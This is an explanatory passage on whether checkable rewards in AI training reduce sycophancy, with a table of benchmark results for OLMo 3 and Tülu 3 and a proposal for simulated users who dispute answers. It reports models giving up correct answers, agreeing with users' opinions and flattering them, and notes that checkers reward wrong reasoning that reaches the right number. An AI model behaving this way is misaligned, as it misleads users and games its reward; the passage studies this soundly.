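For some tasks, developers can train a model without relying on human approval. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and give a reward only if the result is correct. Longer or more flattering answers then don't increase the reward by themselves.

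This does not mean sycophancy will disappear. Two of the models Yang and colleagues studied, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had a final stage of training with checkable rewards after preference training.

| Sycophancy benchmark | OLMo 3: before and after | Tülu 3: before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up correct answers when a user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Agreeing with a user's opinions | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
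| Validating users and avoiding criticism when they ask for advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Checkable rewards did not substantially reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3 or Tülu 3. The largest change was a rise of 11.7 percentage points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions. Yang and colleagues did not test what caused it. Tülu 3's scores hardly changed, so checkable rewards do not always have this effect.

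A checker can reward only what it examines. If it examines only the final number, it gives full marks to a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number. A program that passes every test may still fail on inputs that the tests leave out. A correct answer surrounded by flattery earns the same reward as a plain one, so the reward does not discourage flattery that the model already produces.

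Checking only the first answer also misses whether the model abandons it when the user objects. Developers could extend the exercise by having a simulated user dispute right and wrong answers equally often, then checking the answer at the end of the conversation. Always giving way and never giving way would both lose marks, so the model would have to work out whether the objection was correct. This would work for maths questions, but advice about a quarrel has no known solution to check against, so developers still have to rely on someone's judgement of which answer is better.
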